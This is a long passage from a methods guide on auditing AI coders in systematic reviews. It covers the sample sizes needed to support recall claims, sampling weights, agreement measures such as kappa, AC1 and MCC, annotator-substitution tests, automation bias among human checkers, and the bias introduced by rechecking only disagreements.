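Some teams check whether the AI is good enough before they run it on all the records. They draw a random sample from the full set and have both people and the AI code it. The number of relevant records in the sample matters because recall is calculated only from those records.

If the AI's true recall were 95%, the chance of it correctly identifying all 59 relevant records in a sample would be 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8%. So a perfect score on 59 supports a claim of at least 95% recall. At 2% prevalence, a random sample has to contain about 2,950 records to include 59 relevant ones on average. If the AI misses one, the sample needs 93 relevant records, which takes about 4,650 records in total, almost the whole search in the example.

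A sample with few relevant records gives a very imprecise estimate of recall. DESTINY gives the example of an AI that finds 8 out of 10, where the 95% interval for recall runs from 44% to 97%. Homiar and colleagues' result of 60 out of 60 is just enough to support a claim of 95% recall. Their two updates also had perfect recall for studies finally included, but there were only three such studies in total, and three out of three is compatible with a true recall of 37%.

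The 59-record figure treats the review's records as a sample from an endless supply, which is the right way to judge a tool that the team will use again, for example in future updates. If the team only wants to know how many of this search's roughly 100 relevant records the AI misses, it is enough for the AI to find all 39 relevant records in a smaller sample. At 2% prevalence, that takes about 1,950 records, which is close to the 39% audit of exclusions. Sampling from all the records lets a team stop early if the AI does badly, while auditing the exclusions afterwards avoids duplicate work because people read the inclusions anyway.

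The same arithmetic applies to extracted data. Suppose the AI records the country of 60 studies and people check 12 of them, a 20% sample, without finding an error. Up to 11 of the 60 could still be wrong. That may be tolerable for a descriptive field, but not for one that the analysis uses. The sample should also cover many studies. An article with a confusing layout can cause errors in many fields, so checking 100 items from two articles gives much weaker evidence than checking 100 items from 50 articles.

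### Which interval to use

Madeyski and colleagues advise against the standard intervals, which are based on the binomial distribution and so assume that records are independent, which abstracts on one topic are unlikely to be. They also reject bootstrapping, which redraws records from the sample with replacement, and suggest redrawing smaller subsets without replacement instead.

Their objection matters when a team wants to predict performance on other reviews. It has less force for the audit in the example, because the limit of 28 follows from drawing 460 records at random from a fixed list of 4,600 and requires no assumptions about the abstracts. Redrawing also fails in the most common case, when the audit finds no missed study. No redraw can then contain one, so every redraw gives a recall of 100% and the interval has no width.

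Metzendorf's presentation leaves open which interval to use and whether results from similar tasks could narrow it. In principle, a team could use the AI's results from earlier reviews to reduce the sample it needs in its own. But Covidence found that recall varies widely between reviews, so earlier results would justify only a small reduction.

### Stratified sampling and the weights it needs

Missed studies are probably more common among the exclusions that the AI was unsure about. A team can divide the exclusions into groups, called strata, by the AI's stated confidence or its reason for excluding, and sample some groups more heavily than others. Each missed study then has to count for the number of records that it represents:

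estimated missed studies = sum over groups of (records in the group ÷ records audited) × missed studies found

Leaving out the weights can change the result a great deal. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to screen 2,245 records on software testing. It kept 178 and excluded 2,067. Without seeing Claude's labels, the two researchers then independently coded all 178 kept records and a 10% sample of the exclusions (207 records), drawn in proportion across the exclusion reasons. After settling their differences, they judged 115 of these 385 records relevant, and Claude had kept 114 of the 115.

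Mughal and Bilal report this as a recall of 99.1%. But the 385 records include every inclusion and only a tenth of the exclusions, so the one missed record represents about ten. The weighted recall is 114 out of 124, or 92%, with a one-sided lower 95% limit of about 72%. Mughal and Bilal estimate that about nine more records were missed among the 1,860 exclusions that nobody reread, with a range from 0 to 50, and they list this as a threat to the review's validity. They don't adjust the recall figure for this, though readers are most likely to quote that figure. The practical loss may be smaller than this suggests, because fewer than half of the records that people kept at this stage passed full-text reading.

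Leaving out the sampling weights can also understate recall. In *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), the single author checked a screening rule by drawing 120 of the 1,870 records it included and 120 of the 840 it excluded. The paper estimates that the rule lost 77 eligible records, for a recall of 93.8%. Those totals imply that about 75 of the sampled inclusions and 11 of the sampled exclusions were eligible. Without weights, recall would be 75 out of 86, or 87%, because the sample included a larger share of the exclusions than of the inclusions.

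Sampling doubtful exclusions more heavily finds more missed studies for the same effort, but it weakens what the team can say about the rest. Suppose 600 of the 4,600 exclusions are doubtful, and the team spends its 460 checks on 300 of those and 160 of the 4,000 confident ones. If it finds no missed studies among the 160, there could still be more than 70 in the confident group. A plain 10% sample that found none would have put the limit at 28 for all 4,600 exclusions. A team that wants a guarantee should sample each group in proportion to its size, as Mughal and Bilal did, while one that mainly wants to recover missed studies should check more of the doubtful records.

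*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes an audit that focused on doubtful records. The researchers sampled 150 of 2,343 rejected records, drawing a larger share from those the model had rejected with medium rather than high confidence. People flagged 9 of the 150 as possibly relevant, but none passed full-text review. The researchers still read all the remaining medium-confidence rejections, and the audit added 12 papers to the provisional list that they would have missed if they had stopped at the sample.

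### Rules such as "check 10%"

Some protocols promise to check a fixed share of the AI's exclusions, such as 10% or 20%. The share alone is weak evidence about recall, even though the rule is easy to write and enforce, because the same share supports very different claims depending on how many relevant studies the team has found.

| Relevant studies confirmed among the AI's inclusions | Lowest recall if a 10% audit finds none | Lowest recall if a 20% audit finds none |
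|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 43% |
| 95 | 77% | 88% |
| 950 | 97% | 99% |

A 10% audit can support a strong claim in a large review, but in a small one even 20% is far too little, and the team would do better to read all the exclusions. A 10% audit also can't be relied on to detect missed studies. If the AI missed 5, the audit will find none of them 59% of the time.

A fixed number of records is no better, because the same sample result can be consistent with very different levels of recall. Lawyers have this problem when software sorts documents for a court case and they must show that few relevant ones were discarded. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* compares two cases. In both, the lawyers sample 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones, which implies that 400 to 3,000 relevant documents remain among those discarded. Recall is between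 91% and 99% if they have found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they have found 4,000. ACEDS recommends the approach used above, which is to start from the minimum recall, work out how many missed documents it allows, and choose the sample size from that.

A percentage in a protocol is therefore best read as the amount of checking a team can manage. Even if a team can check only 10% of the records, the audit is worth doing, because it will usually expose an AI that has badly misapplied the criteria. If an AI missed 50 studies, a 10% audit would fail to catch any of them only about once in 200 times. The review should then report the lowest recall that the audit supports, and shouldn't describe the AI as validated just because the audit found no errors.

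### The case for a lower confidence level

Audits need large samples partly because they aim for 95% confidence. DESTINY notes that an AI would have to get almost 40 out of 40 instances right before a 95% interval excluded a recall of 90%, and suggests that such a high level may not be appropriate here. With a 50% interval, 14 out of 14 would be enough. In the 5,000-record example, if a 10% audit found no missed studies, an 80% one-sided limit would put the maximum number missed at 15, and the lowest recall would be 86% instead of 77%. Showing 95% recall would take about 1,080 audited exclusions instead of 1,810.

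The best argument for a lower level is that a single human screener's recall is also uncertain. Teams that rely on one screener almost never measure that person's recall, which is typically about 87%. If a team rejects an AI coder with an estimated recall of 93% because its lower limit is 80%, and then has one person screen alone, the review may well be worse.

Wrongly excluded studies stay lost, and AI recall varies so much between reviews that it could well be poor in any given one. An 80% confidence limit can be wrong in up to one audit in five.

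An 80% level seems reasonable for a rapid review that would otherwise have a single screener, or for one where another search method, such as following citations, could recover missed studies. A review that supports a treatment guideline should keep to 95% despite the extra reading. Whichever level the protocol sets, the team should publish the numbers of records excluded, records audited, missed studies found and relevant studies confirmed. If the audit used a simple random sample, readers can use these four counts to calculate the limit at a different level.

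## Choosing and reporting agreement measures

Once people and an AI coder have judged the same records, the team needs to report how well the two sets of decisions match. Several formulas measure this, and they can give very different results on screening data. Yamoah and colleagues compared their model's decisions on 8,277 abstracts with a person's. Cohen's kappa was 0.045, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while Gwet's AC1, another common measure, was 0.84. The formulas differ mainly in how they treat the many irrelevant records that both coders exclude.

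### The measures on one table of 1,000 records

Suppose a person and an AI coder each screen the same 1,000 records.

| | Person includes | Person excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI includes | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| AI excludes | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Percentage agreement is the share of records on which both gave the same answer, here (15 + 955) / 1,000, or 97%.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

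kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement the person and the AI would reach if each kept their own inclusion rate but picked records at random. The person includes 2% of records and the AI includes 4%, so Pe is 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.96, or 0.942, and kappa is 0.49.

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) always sets Pe to one half, so the formula simplifies to 2 × Po − 1, which gives 0.94. Gwet's AC1 uses 2p(1 − p) for Pe, where p is the average of the two inclusion rates. Here p is 3%, Pe is 0.058 and AC1 is 0.97.

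Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the share of records on which the codes differ (3%). De is the share of pairs that would differ if all 2,000 codes were paired at random (5.8%). Alpha is 1 − Do/De, or 0.48. With two coders and a yes-or-no question, alpha hardly differs from kappa, but it also works with more coders, missing answers and ordered categories such as low, unclear and high risk of bias.

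The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the two lists, with 1 for include and 0 for exclude:

MCC = (15 × 955 − 25 × 5) / √(40 × 960 × 20 × 980) = 0.52

Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, if the person's decisions are correct.

A useful test of any measure is to apply it to a coder who excludes every record unread.

| Measure | AI coder | Coder who excludes everything |
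|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 97% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| MCC | 0.52 | Undefined (zero divided by zero) |
| Recall | 75% | 0% |

Percentage agreement, PABAK and AC1 all rank the useless coder above the one that found 15 studies.

### The dispute over kappa when relevant records are rare

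Many statisticians nevertheless distrust kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace the dispute to 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes. The first is that kappa can be low when agreement is high. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, a pair of raters agrees on 85 of 100 cases, but kappa is 0.70 when the raters call about half of the cases positive and 0.32 when they call nearly 90% positive.

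The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they call cases positive. In two examples with 60% agreement, kappa is 0.13 when the raters call 60% and 70% of cases positive, and 0.26 when they call 60% and 30% positive.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. In the 1,000 records, positive agreement is 2 × 15 / (40 + 20), or 50%, and negative agreement is 98.5%. Byrt and colleagues proposed PABAK in 1993, but they advised anyone reporting kappa to add one index for prevalence and another for bias, the gap between the coders' inclusion rates. PABAK alone gives no more information than percentage agreement.

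Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that kappa overestimates chance agreement when nearly all cases fall into one category. In his model, raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and a guess produces agreement half the time. Guessing can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates how often it happens as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of ratings in one of the two categories. This estimate is 1 when the ratings are evenly split and close to 0 when almost all are the same. Half of it is Pe, the chance agreement used in AC1. On this reasoning, two screeners who exclude 97% of records are mostly not guessing, so little of their agreement is due to chance.

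One of Gwet's examples shows why this reasoning suits some tasks better than others. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, and only one of them finds it in each of the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet expects such raters to be reliable, which is sensible if the trait is what matters. But suppose the 118 are records that two screeners both excluded. The screeners then kept seven records between them but did not agree on any of those seven, which is a very poor result for a review.

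The model behind AC1 also fits AI coders badly because it assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is right, whereas an AI that has misread a criterion will apply the misreading consistently. Gwet's analysis of kappa assumes that each rater recognises positives and negatives equally well, but the AI coder in the example recognises 75% of relevant records and 97% of irrelevant ones.

Kappa's fall at low prevalence is informative. Suppose two coders are each right on 95% of relevant and 95% of irrelevant records, with unrelated errors. Kappa is 0.81 if half of the records are relevant and 0.25 if 2% are. In 10,000 records with 200 relevant ones, each coder would keep 680, and only 205 would be on both lists. The coders are equally skilled in both cases, so kappa is a poor measure of their skill here, but its low value at 2% prevalence reflects how little their lists of inclusions overlap.

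Shankar and Bangdiwala compared several measures on 14 tables and recommended Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to percentage agreement when most cases fall into one category. This is a drawback for screening, because B is higher for the coder who excludes everything (0.98) than for the AI coder above (0.97).

A team that calculates every measure and reports the highest will usually report AC1 or PABAK, because relevant records are rare in screening. Teams should therefore name their measure in the protocol. Yamoah and colleagues reported kappa, PABAK (0.73) and AC1 side by side, which is fairer to readers, but called the agreement strong on the basis of AC1. The model's recall and precision are more informative for a review team than these agreement measures.

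### Raw counts and the cost of a missed study

Readers can calculate any of these measures from the four counts in the two-by-two table, but few papers report all four. Madeyski and colleagues found complete counts in only 7 of the 29 papers they examined, and enough information to reconstruct them in another 4. Seventeen papers reported accuracy, and three reported MCC. Five claimed that a model saved work, but none weighed this benefit against the consequences of missing studies.

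Madeyski and colleagues recommend MCC because it uses all four counts and is near zero for a coder no better than chance. But MCC gives a missed study the same importance as an unnecessary inclusion. They therefore propose a weighted version, WMCC, which multiplies the counts of found and missed relevant records by a weight (10 by default) before applying the same formula. In the 1,000-record table, the 15 found and 5 missed become 150 and 50, and the coefficient rises from 0.52 to 0.76.

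That rise doesn't mean the AI coder is any better. Multiplying the relevant records by ten gives the MCC that the coder would have if relevant records were ten times as common, so WMCC is only useful for comparing coders on the same records. The choice of weight can greatly affect that comparison. Madeyski and colleagues recalculated results from Huotala and colleagues' earlier test of nine models, including those for one review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant.

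| Measure used to choose the model | Model chosen | Relevant records found | Records left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 (37%) | 402 |
| MCC | GPT-4.1 mini | 289 (56%) | 620 |
| WMCC | GPT-4o | 485 (94%) | 2,228 |
| Recall | GPT-4.1 nano | 505 (98%) | 8,103 |

The recall row leaves out a model that included everything. These models are obsolete, but the same choice arises with current ones. The best model by MCC differed from the best by WMCC in 12 of the 22 reviews where Madeyski and colleagues could calculate both, and in each of those 12 the best model changed at a weight below 7.

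Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge that the default of 10 has no independent basis, and they suggest asking the people who commissioned the review how serious a missed study would be for them. WMCC can also give odd results. In a review with 134 records, a lenient setting missed 14 relevant studies, while a strict one missed 16 but kept 18 fewer irrelevant records. WMCC is clearly higher for the strict setting, at 0.33 against 0.20. But if each missed study counts as 10 and each irrelevant record kept counts as 1, the lenient setting is slightly better, with a total of 175 against 177.

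GPT-4o also ranks first by the plain count in the larger review, and readers can redo the count with their own weight in a few seconds. The plain count seems the better choice for most teams, as long as they publish the four counts.

### What agreement cannot show

The 955 records that both coders excluded count as agreement whether or not the coders were right. If five of them are relevant, the person found 20 of the 25 relevant records and the AI found 15. The AI's recall is then 60% instead of 75%, but every agreement figure stays the same. Shared misses are a practical risk because repeated runs of one model, and even models from different developers, miss many of the same studies.

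Agreement measures also ignore which coder made which decision. If the two disagreement counts were swapped, so that the person alone included 25 records and the AI alone included 5, agreement would still be 97%, kappa 0.49 and MCC 0.52. But the AI would find only 15 of the person's 40 inclusions, and its recall would drop from 75% to 38%.

Recall avoids this by treating one set of answers as correct. Madeyski and colleagues argue that kappa suits comparing two fallible coders and recall suits scoring one coder against a reference standard, so authors shouldn't calculate both from the same table. A team can meet this objection by using two tables, calculating kappa from the separate answers of the AI and one person, and recall from the AI's answers and the settled human decisions.

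### Human agreement on the same records

An AI coder's kappa of 0.49 could be poor or close to human performance, depending on how well two people agree on the same task. In Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of risk-of-bias ratings, for example, ChatGPT-o3 often disagreed with the new human panel, but the panel disagreed with the original reviewers nearly as often.

The two comparisons need to use the same records, because agreement depends on prevalence. Yamoah and colleagues' model had a kappa of 0.875 on its small test set, where relevant records were common, and 0.045 on the full set, where they were rare. If a team measured human agreement in a pilot with many relevant records but AI agreement on the full search, the AI would look far worse than the people even if it were equally good.

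When inclusions are rare, percentage agreement is as uninformative for people as it is for an AI. Yamoah and colleagues report that three people agreed on more than 99% of 273 abstracts. Only about 2% of their records were relevant, so 273 typical abstracts would contain five or six relevant ones, and three people who excluded every abstract would have agreed on 100%.

It is also unfair to score both the AI and a person against the settled decisions, because the person helped make them. A fairer method is to compare the AI with each of the two people, and the two people with each other. If the AI agrees with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other, it is behaving like another human coder, including in any mistakes the people share.

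### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result.

1. At least three people and the AI code the same random sample, typically 50 to 100 items.
2. The team sets one person aside. For each item, it checks whether the AI or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
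3. A paired t-test compares the share of items on which the AI did at least as well with the person's share. The AI gets a margin because it is cheaper, which is 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. The team repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin images, every model they tried passed for colour but struggled with shape. A team using the test for data extraction should therefore run it for each field.

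The basic version of the test fails badly in screening. Suppose three experts classify 100 records perfectly, two of the records are relevant, and the AI excludes everything. The AI does at least as well as each expert on 98% of records, and each expert does at least as well as the AI on 100%. With a margin of 0.2, the test counts the AI as beating all three experts, even though it missed both relevant records.

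Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gives the most common answer can pass, and they offer a correction that gives rare answers more weight. With it, the AI in the example scores 50% against the experts' 100% and fails. But the two relevant records now carry half of the total weight, and by their formula the 100 records are equivalent to only about 8 equally weighted ones. A sample of 50 to 100 items may be enough for a category with a fairly even split, but not for screening.

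A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), avoids the problem by using chance-corrected agreement. It draws three human answers for each item, replaces one with the AI's and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the two panels. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items, and the AI passes if the rise in disagreement is reliably no more than about 10%. In the example, replacing one expert with the AI that excludes everything would cut alpha from 1.00 to 0.49, so the AI would fail.

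Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough, though a screening sample of that size would contain only a few relevant records. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. That probably rules out RoB 2 ratings, because even trained people rarely reach that level of agreement on them.

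Both tests need three human answers per item, while most reviews have two. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for teams with one expert, which tests whether the AI matches the expert more closely than a non-expert does. It would suit a review where one experienced lead works with student screeners. In every version, a pass means that the AI can stand in for a typical member of the group, but the group may still miss too many studies.

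### Labels such as "substantial"

Authors often describe kappa values in words using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch admitted that the bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide.

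The label for agreement, such as "moderate" or "substantial", depends on the measure as much as on the coders. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders had a moderate kappa of 0.565 and a substantial AC1 of 0.757. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the bands that define these labels to AC1. The AI coder in the 1,000-record example would have moderate agreement by kappa and almost perfect agreement by AC1, and so would a coder with half its recall. Changing a measure's scale has a similar effect. Madeyski and colleagues found papers that had rescaled MCC from its usual range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, which turned values of 0.28 to 0.53 into 0.64 to 0.77.

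A single label also hides how uncertain kappa is. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens point out in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa's standard errors are typically large when some categories are much more common than others. For the 1,000 records, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.64, which spans the labels from fair to substantial. Agreement between human coders on the same records is a better benchmark than any of these labels.

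### Agreement on extracted numbers

Kappa isn't suitable for numbers such as sample sizes, because it counts 99 and 100 as simply different answers. A common alternative is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between studies / (variance between studies + variance between coders + remaining variance)

Some versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient leave out the variance between coders. They can give a perfect score to an AI that always records a value five units too high, so a team should use the version for absolute agreement and name it.

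Even that version of the ICC can hide serious errors when studies differ greatly in size. Suppose the true sample sizes of five trials are 40, 60, 80, 100 and 2,000, and the AI gets four right but records 180 instead of 80. The ICC is 0.999, because the largest trial accounts for nearly all the variance. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of studies as well as on the coders.

Agreement within a tolerance is easier to interpret. It is the share of values on which the two coders differ by no more than a preset limit. In this example it is 4 out of 5. For counts printed in the article, the limit should be zero. For values read off a graph, a team might allow 5% of the axis range. The limit should be small enough that an error within it wouldn't noticeably change the pooled result. The team should also list the differences that exceed the limit, since one large error can matter more than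 ten small ones.

### A minimum set to report

A reader can judge how well an AI coder did if the review gives five things:

- The raw counts. For abstract screening and full-text screening separately, these are the four cells of the two-by-two table and the number of records that the AI failed to classify. For extraction, they are the numbers of correct, wrong and missed answers in each field.
- Recall against the settled human decisions, with its interval. For 15 out of 20 this is 75%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 91%. Where the sample includes only some of the AI's exclusions, recall also needs the sampling weights.
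- One chance-corrected measure, named in the protocol. Cohen's kappa suits two coders and a yes-or-no decision, and Krippendorff's alpha suits several coders or ordered categories. AC1 can appear next to either, but not alone. For extracted numbers, agreement within a tolerance takes the place of this measure.
- The same measure for two people on the same records. If only one person coded them, the review should state that no human comparison exists.
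- Agreement before adjudication. The team should save each coder's first answers, because once the coders have settled their differences they agree on everything. If a person changed an answer after seeing the AI's, the first answer is the one to count.

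## How people should check, and what to do when they find errors

People can check an AI coder by coding the study themselves before they see its answer, or by verifying its answer. Verification can save time, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. This bias leaves errors in the data and distorts any accuracy figure the team calculates from the human codes.

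### Experiments on automation bias

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports preregistered experiments on abstract screening with 977 students, graduates and professionals. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see an AI recommendation, an AI disapproval or no AI input. People's inclusion decisions consistently shifted towards the AI's verdict. The name of the journal, which the researchers also varied, had little effect.

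Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task similar to sorting studies into categories that the reviewers invented. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label two sets of community conversations. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts about health and vaccination with 20 themes. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When workers coded without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, their labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw the suggestions first, the overlap was 81 to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster.

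Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, even though its answers were the same both times. The blind labels were an imperfect standard, because the workers agreed poorly with one another. Still, a team measuring its AI's accuracy can't use codes that the AI influenced.

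Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task closer to data extraction. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors.

| Planted error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as confused digits | 82% |
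| Real number from the wrong cell, such as another year | 77% |
| Number that breaks the definition in the instructions | 31% |

If an AI gets 15 of 300 values wrong, a checker who catches 77% of the errors leaves three or four in the data, and one who catches 31% leaves about ten. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures unaided, so they can't tell how many errors were missed because of automation bias and how many because the task was hard.

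Other evidence supports verification more strongly. In the extraction study by Gartlehner and colleagues, people who verified Claude's output were slightly more accurate than the human-only team. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two medical researchers were 80% accurate working alone and 85% accurate when they could see an AI's extraction, which also reduced the time they took by 27%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the result.

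Reviewers working on their own review are more like those experts, so the crowd-worker results probably overstate the problem for them. Even so, blind coding is safer for screening, for judgements such as risk of bias, and for every audit sample. Verification is reasonable for facts printed in the article.

The order of human and AI work also matters when the AI is only an extra check. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people finished extracting the data before they looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5's version. This saved no labour, but it kept the AI from influencing their first answers.

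### Who should check, and in what conditions

A checker has to know the criteria better than the AI does. Sanghera and colleagues had three researchers rescreen the 800 abstracts in their development set, and each found only 72 to 78% of the relevant studies. One such person auditing the AI's exclusions would overlook about a quarter of the relevant studies in the sample. Checkers should therefore have taken part in the codebook pilot and reached good agreement with a second person during it. Checking definitions also takes subject knowledge, since Beck and colleagues' participants mostly missed errors in definitions.

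Beck and colleagues surveyed some participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct values. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. It seems sensible not to let the person who wrote the prompt or argued for the tool be its only checker.

The checking form can discourage corrections. When Beck and colleagues required people to type the right value after flagging an error, people flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong values. A team can avoid this by letting the checker flag a value with one click and having someone else look up the correct one. It can also make accepting an answer take as much effort as rejecting it, for example by asking the checker to mark the place in the article either way.

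People's standards also shift during long tasks. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* cites research in which screeners gradually reinterpreted the criteria. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each later one, which could reflect practice or fading attention. Short sessions limit fatigue, and a random order of records keeps its effects from being concentrated in one group of studies.

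A team can measure how well its checkers catch errors by copying Beck and colleagues' design. The team plants, say, 20 wrong values among the AI's answers, counts how many the checker catches, and then restores the correct values. A checker who catches 14 is probably missing about 30% of the AI's real errors of the same type.

### Making the AI quote its source

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can increase people's reliance on a machine's wrong answers, but reduce it when checking an answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A quoted sentence with its page number makes an extracted number easy to check. An AI's paragraph on why an abstract fails the criteria mostly gives the checker an argument for agreeing, so they shouldn't see it before deciding.

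For each extracted value, the prompt can ask for:

- the exact passage, or the table's title with the row and column headings;
- the page number;
- the group, time point and unit that the value refers to;
- "not reported" with a list of the sections searched, if there is no value.

Software can then search the article for each quoted passage and flag any that isn't there, so that people don't spend time checking invented quotations. A genuine quotation can still support the wrong answer. It would help a checker notice a miscopied number or a wrong column, but not a number that doesn't fit the review's definition, so the checker also needs to see the codebook's rule beside the value. When the AI answers "not reported", the list of sections it searched is only a starting point, because it may have overlooked the number in one of them.

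RobotReviewer, a 2016 program that rates risk of bias, also extracts the sentences that support each rating. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* cites a test on 52 trials in which the program cut the average time per trial from 824 seconds to 755, or about 8%.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters the AI

If a team corrects its audit by rechecking only the records where the AI and the human checkers disagreed, the records that both got wrong in the same way still count as correct for the AI.

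Suppose an audit contains 100 truly relevant records. The settled human decisions find 90 of them and wrongly include 10 irrelevant records. The AI finds 80 of the relevant records and rejects the 10 irrelevant ones. Its true recall is 80%, but its recall measured against the human decisions depends on whether the AI and the people miss the same records.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
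|---|---|---|
| Both find | 72 | 78 |
| Only people find | 18 | 12 |
| Only the AI finds | 8 | 2 |
| Neither finds | 2 | 8 |
| Recall against the original human codes | 72% (72 of 100) | 78% (78 of 100) |
| Recall after rechecking disagreements | 82% (80 of 98) | 87% (80 of 92) |

Rechecking only the disagreements inflates the AI's measured accuracy slightly when the human's and the AI's errors are unrelated, and more when they make the same errors, as they often do in screening. Automation bias may raise the figure further if the person rechecking can see which answer came from the AI.

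Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* describes a simulation of the problem with 100 records. In one run, an AI slightly worse than its human coders had a true recall of 77%, but its measured recall was 63% against the settled human codes and 80% after a person rechecked the disagreements. In a second run, with an AI slightly better than the human coders, the recheck brought measured recall back to its true value of 81% but left measured precision too low. Each run had only 31 relevant records, so one record moved recall by three points, and the size of the bias in these runs means little.

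Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long known of the same problem. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* lists "discrepant testing" among the sources of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. Review teams could copy the practice in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, where researchers retested samples on which the new test and the standard method disagreed and reported the results, but calculated the test's performance from the original comparison.

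A team has two good options:

1. Two people code the whole audit sample blind and settle their differences without seeing the AI's answers. The team scores the AI against those codes and reports any later recheck separately.
2. If only one person coded the sample, a second person rechecks the disagreements together with a random share of the agreements, without knowing which is which. Suppose the AI and the first person agreed on 180 records and disagreed on 20. The second person rechecks the 20 and a random 45 of the 180, and each error among the 45 counts four times.

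The second option is a simple version of the method in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026). An expert codes many of the records on which human coders disagree and a smaller share of those on which they agree. The researcher sets both rates in advance, and neither may be zero. In the paper's tests, adding the other human codes to the expert's cut the typical error by 10 to 17%. The simulated tests had 50,000 records each, far more than most reviews, so the gain for an ordinary team is uncertain.

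### After a failed audit

1. Grade the errors. The team sorts them into major, moderate and inconsequential, as CESAR does. A prompt with ten inconsequential differences may be fit for use, while one with two major errors probably isn't.
2. Look for a pattern. Errors with a common cause may need only one new rule.
3. Revise the prompt, or return the task to people.
4. Test the new prompt on records that played no part in revising it, then run it on everything, including records that the old prompt coded correctly. A new rule can introduce new errors.

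In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern by collecting the disagreements between people and language models in six software engineering reviews and sorting them by cause. The counts in their results table add up to 108.

| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The model inferred the wrong topic | 36 |
| The paper was about a neighbouring topic | 23 |
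| The boundary of a term was unclear | 19 |
| The abstract left out the deciding information | 13 |
| The model gave a keyword too much weight | 8 |
| The people were wrong | 5 |
| The review combined its criteria in an unclear way | 4 |

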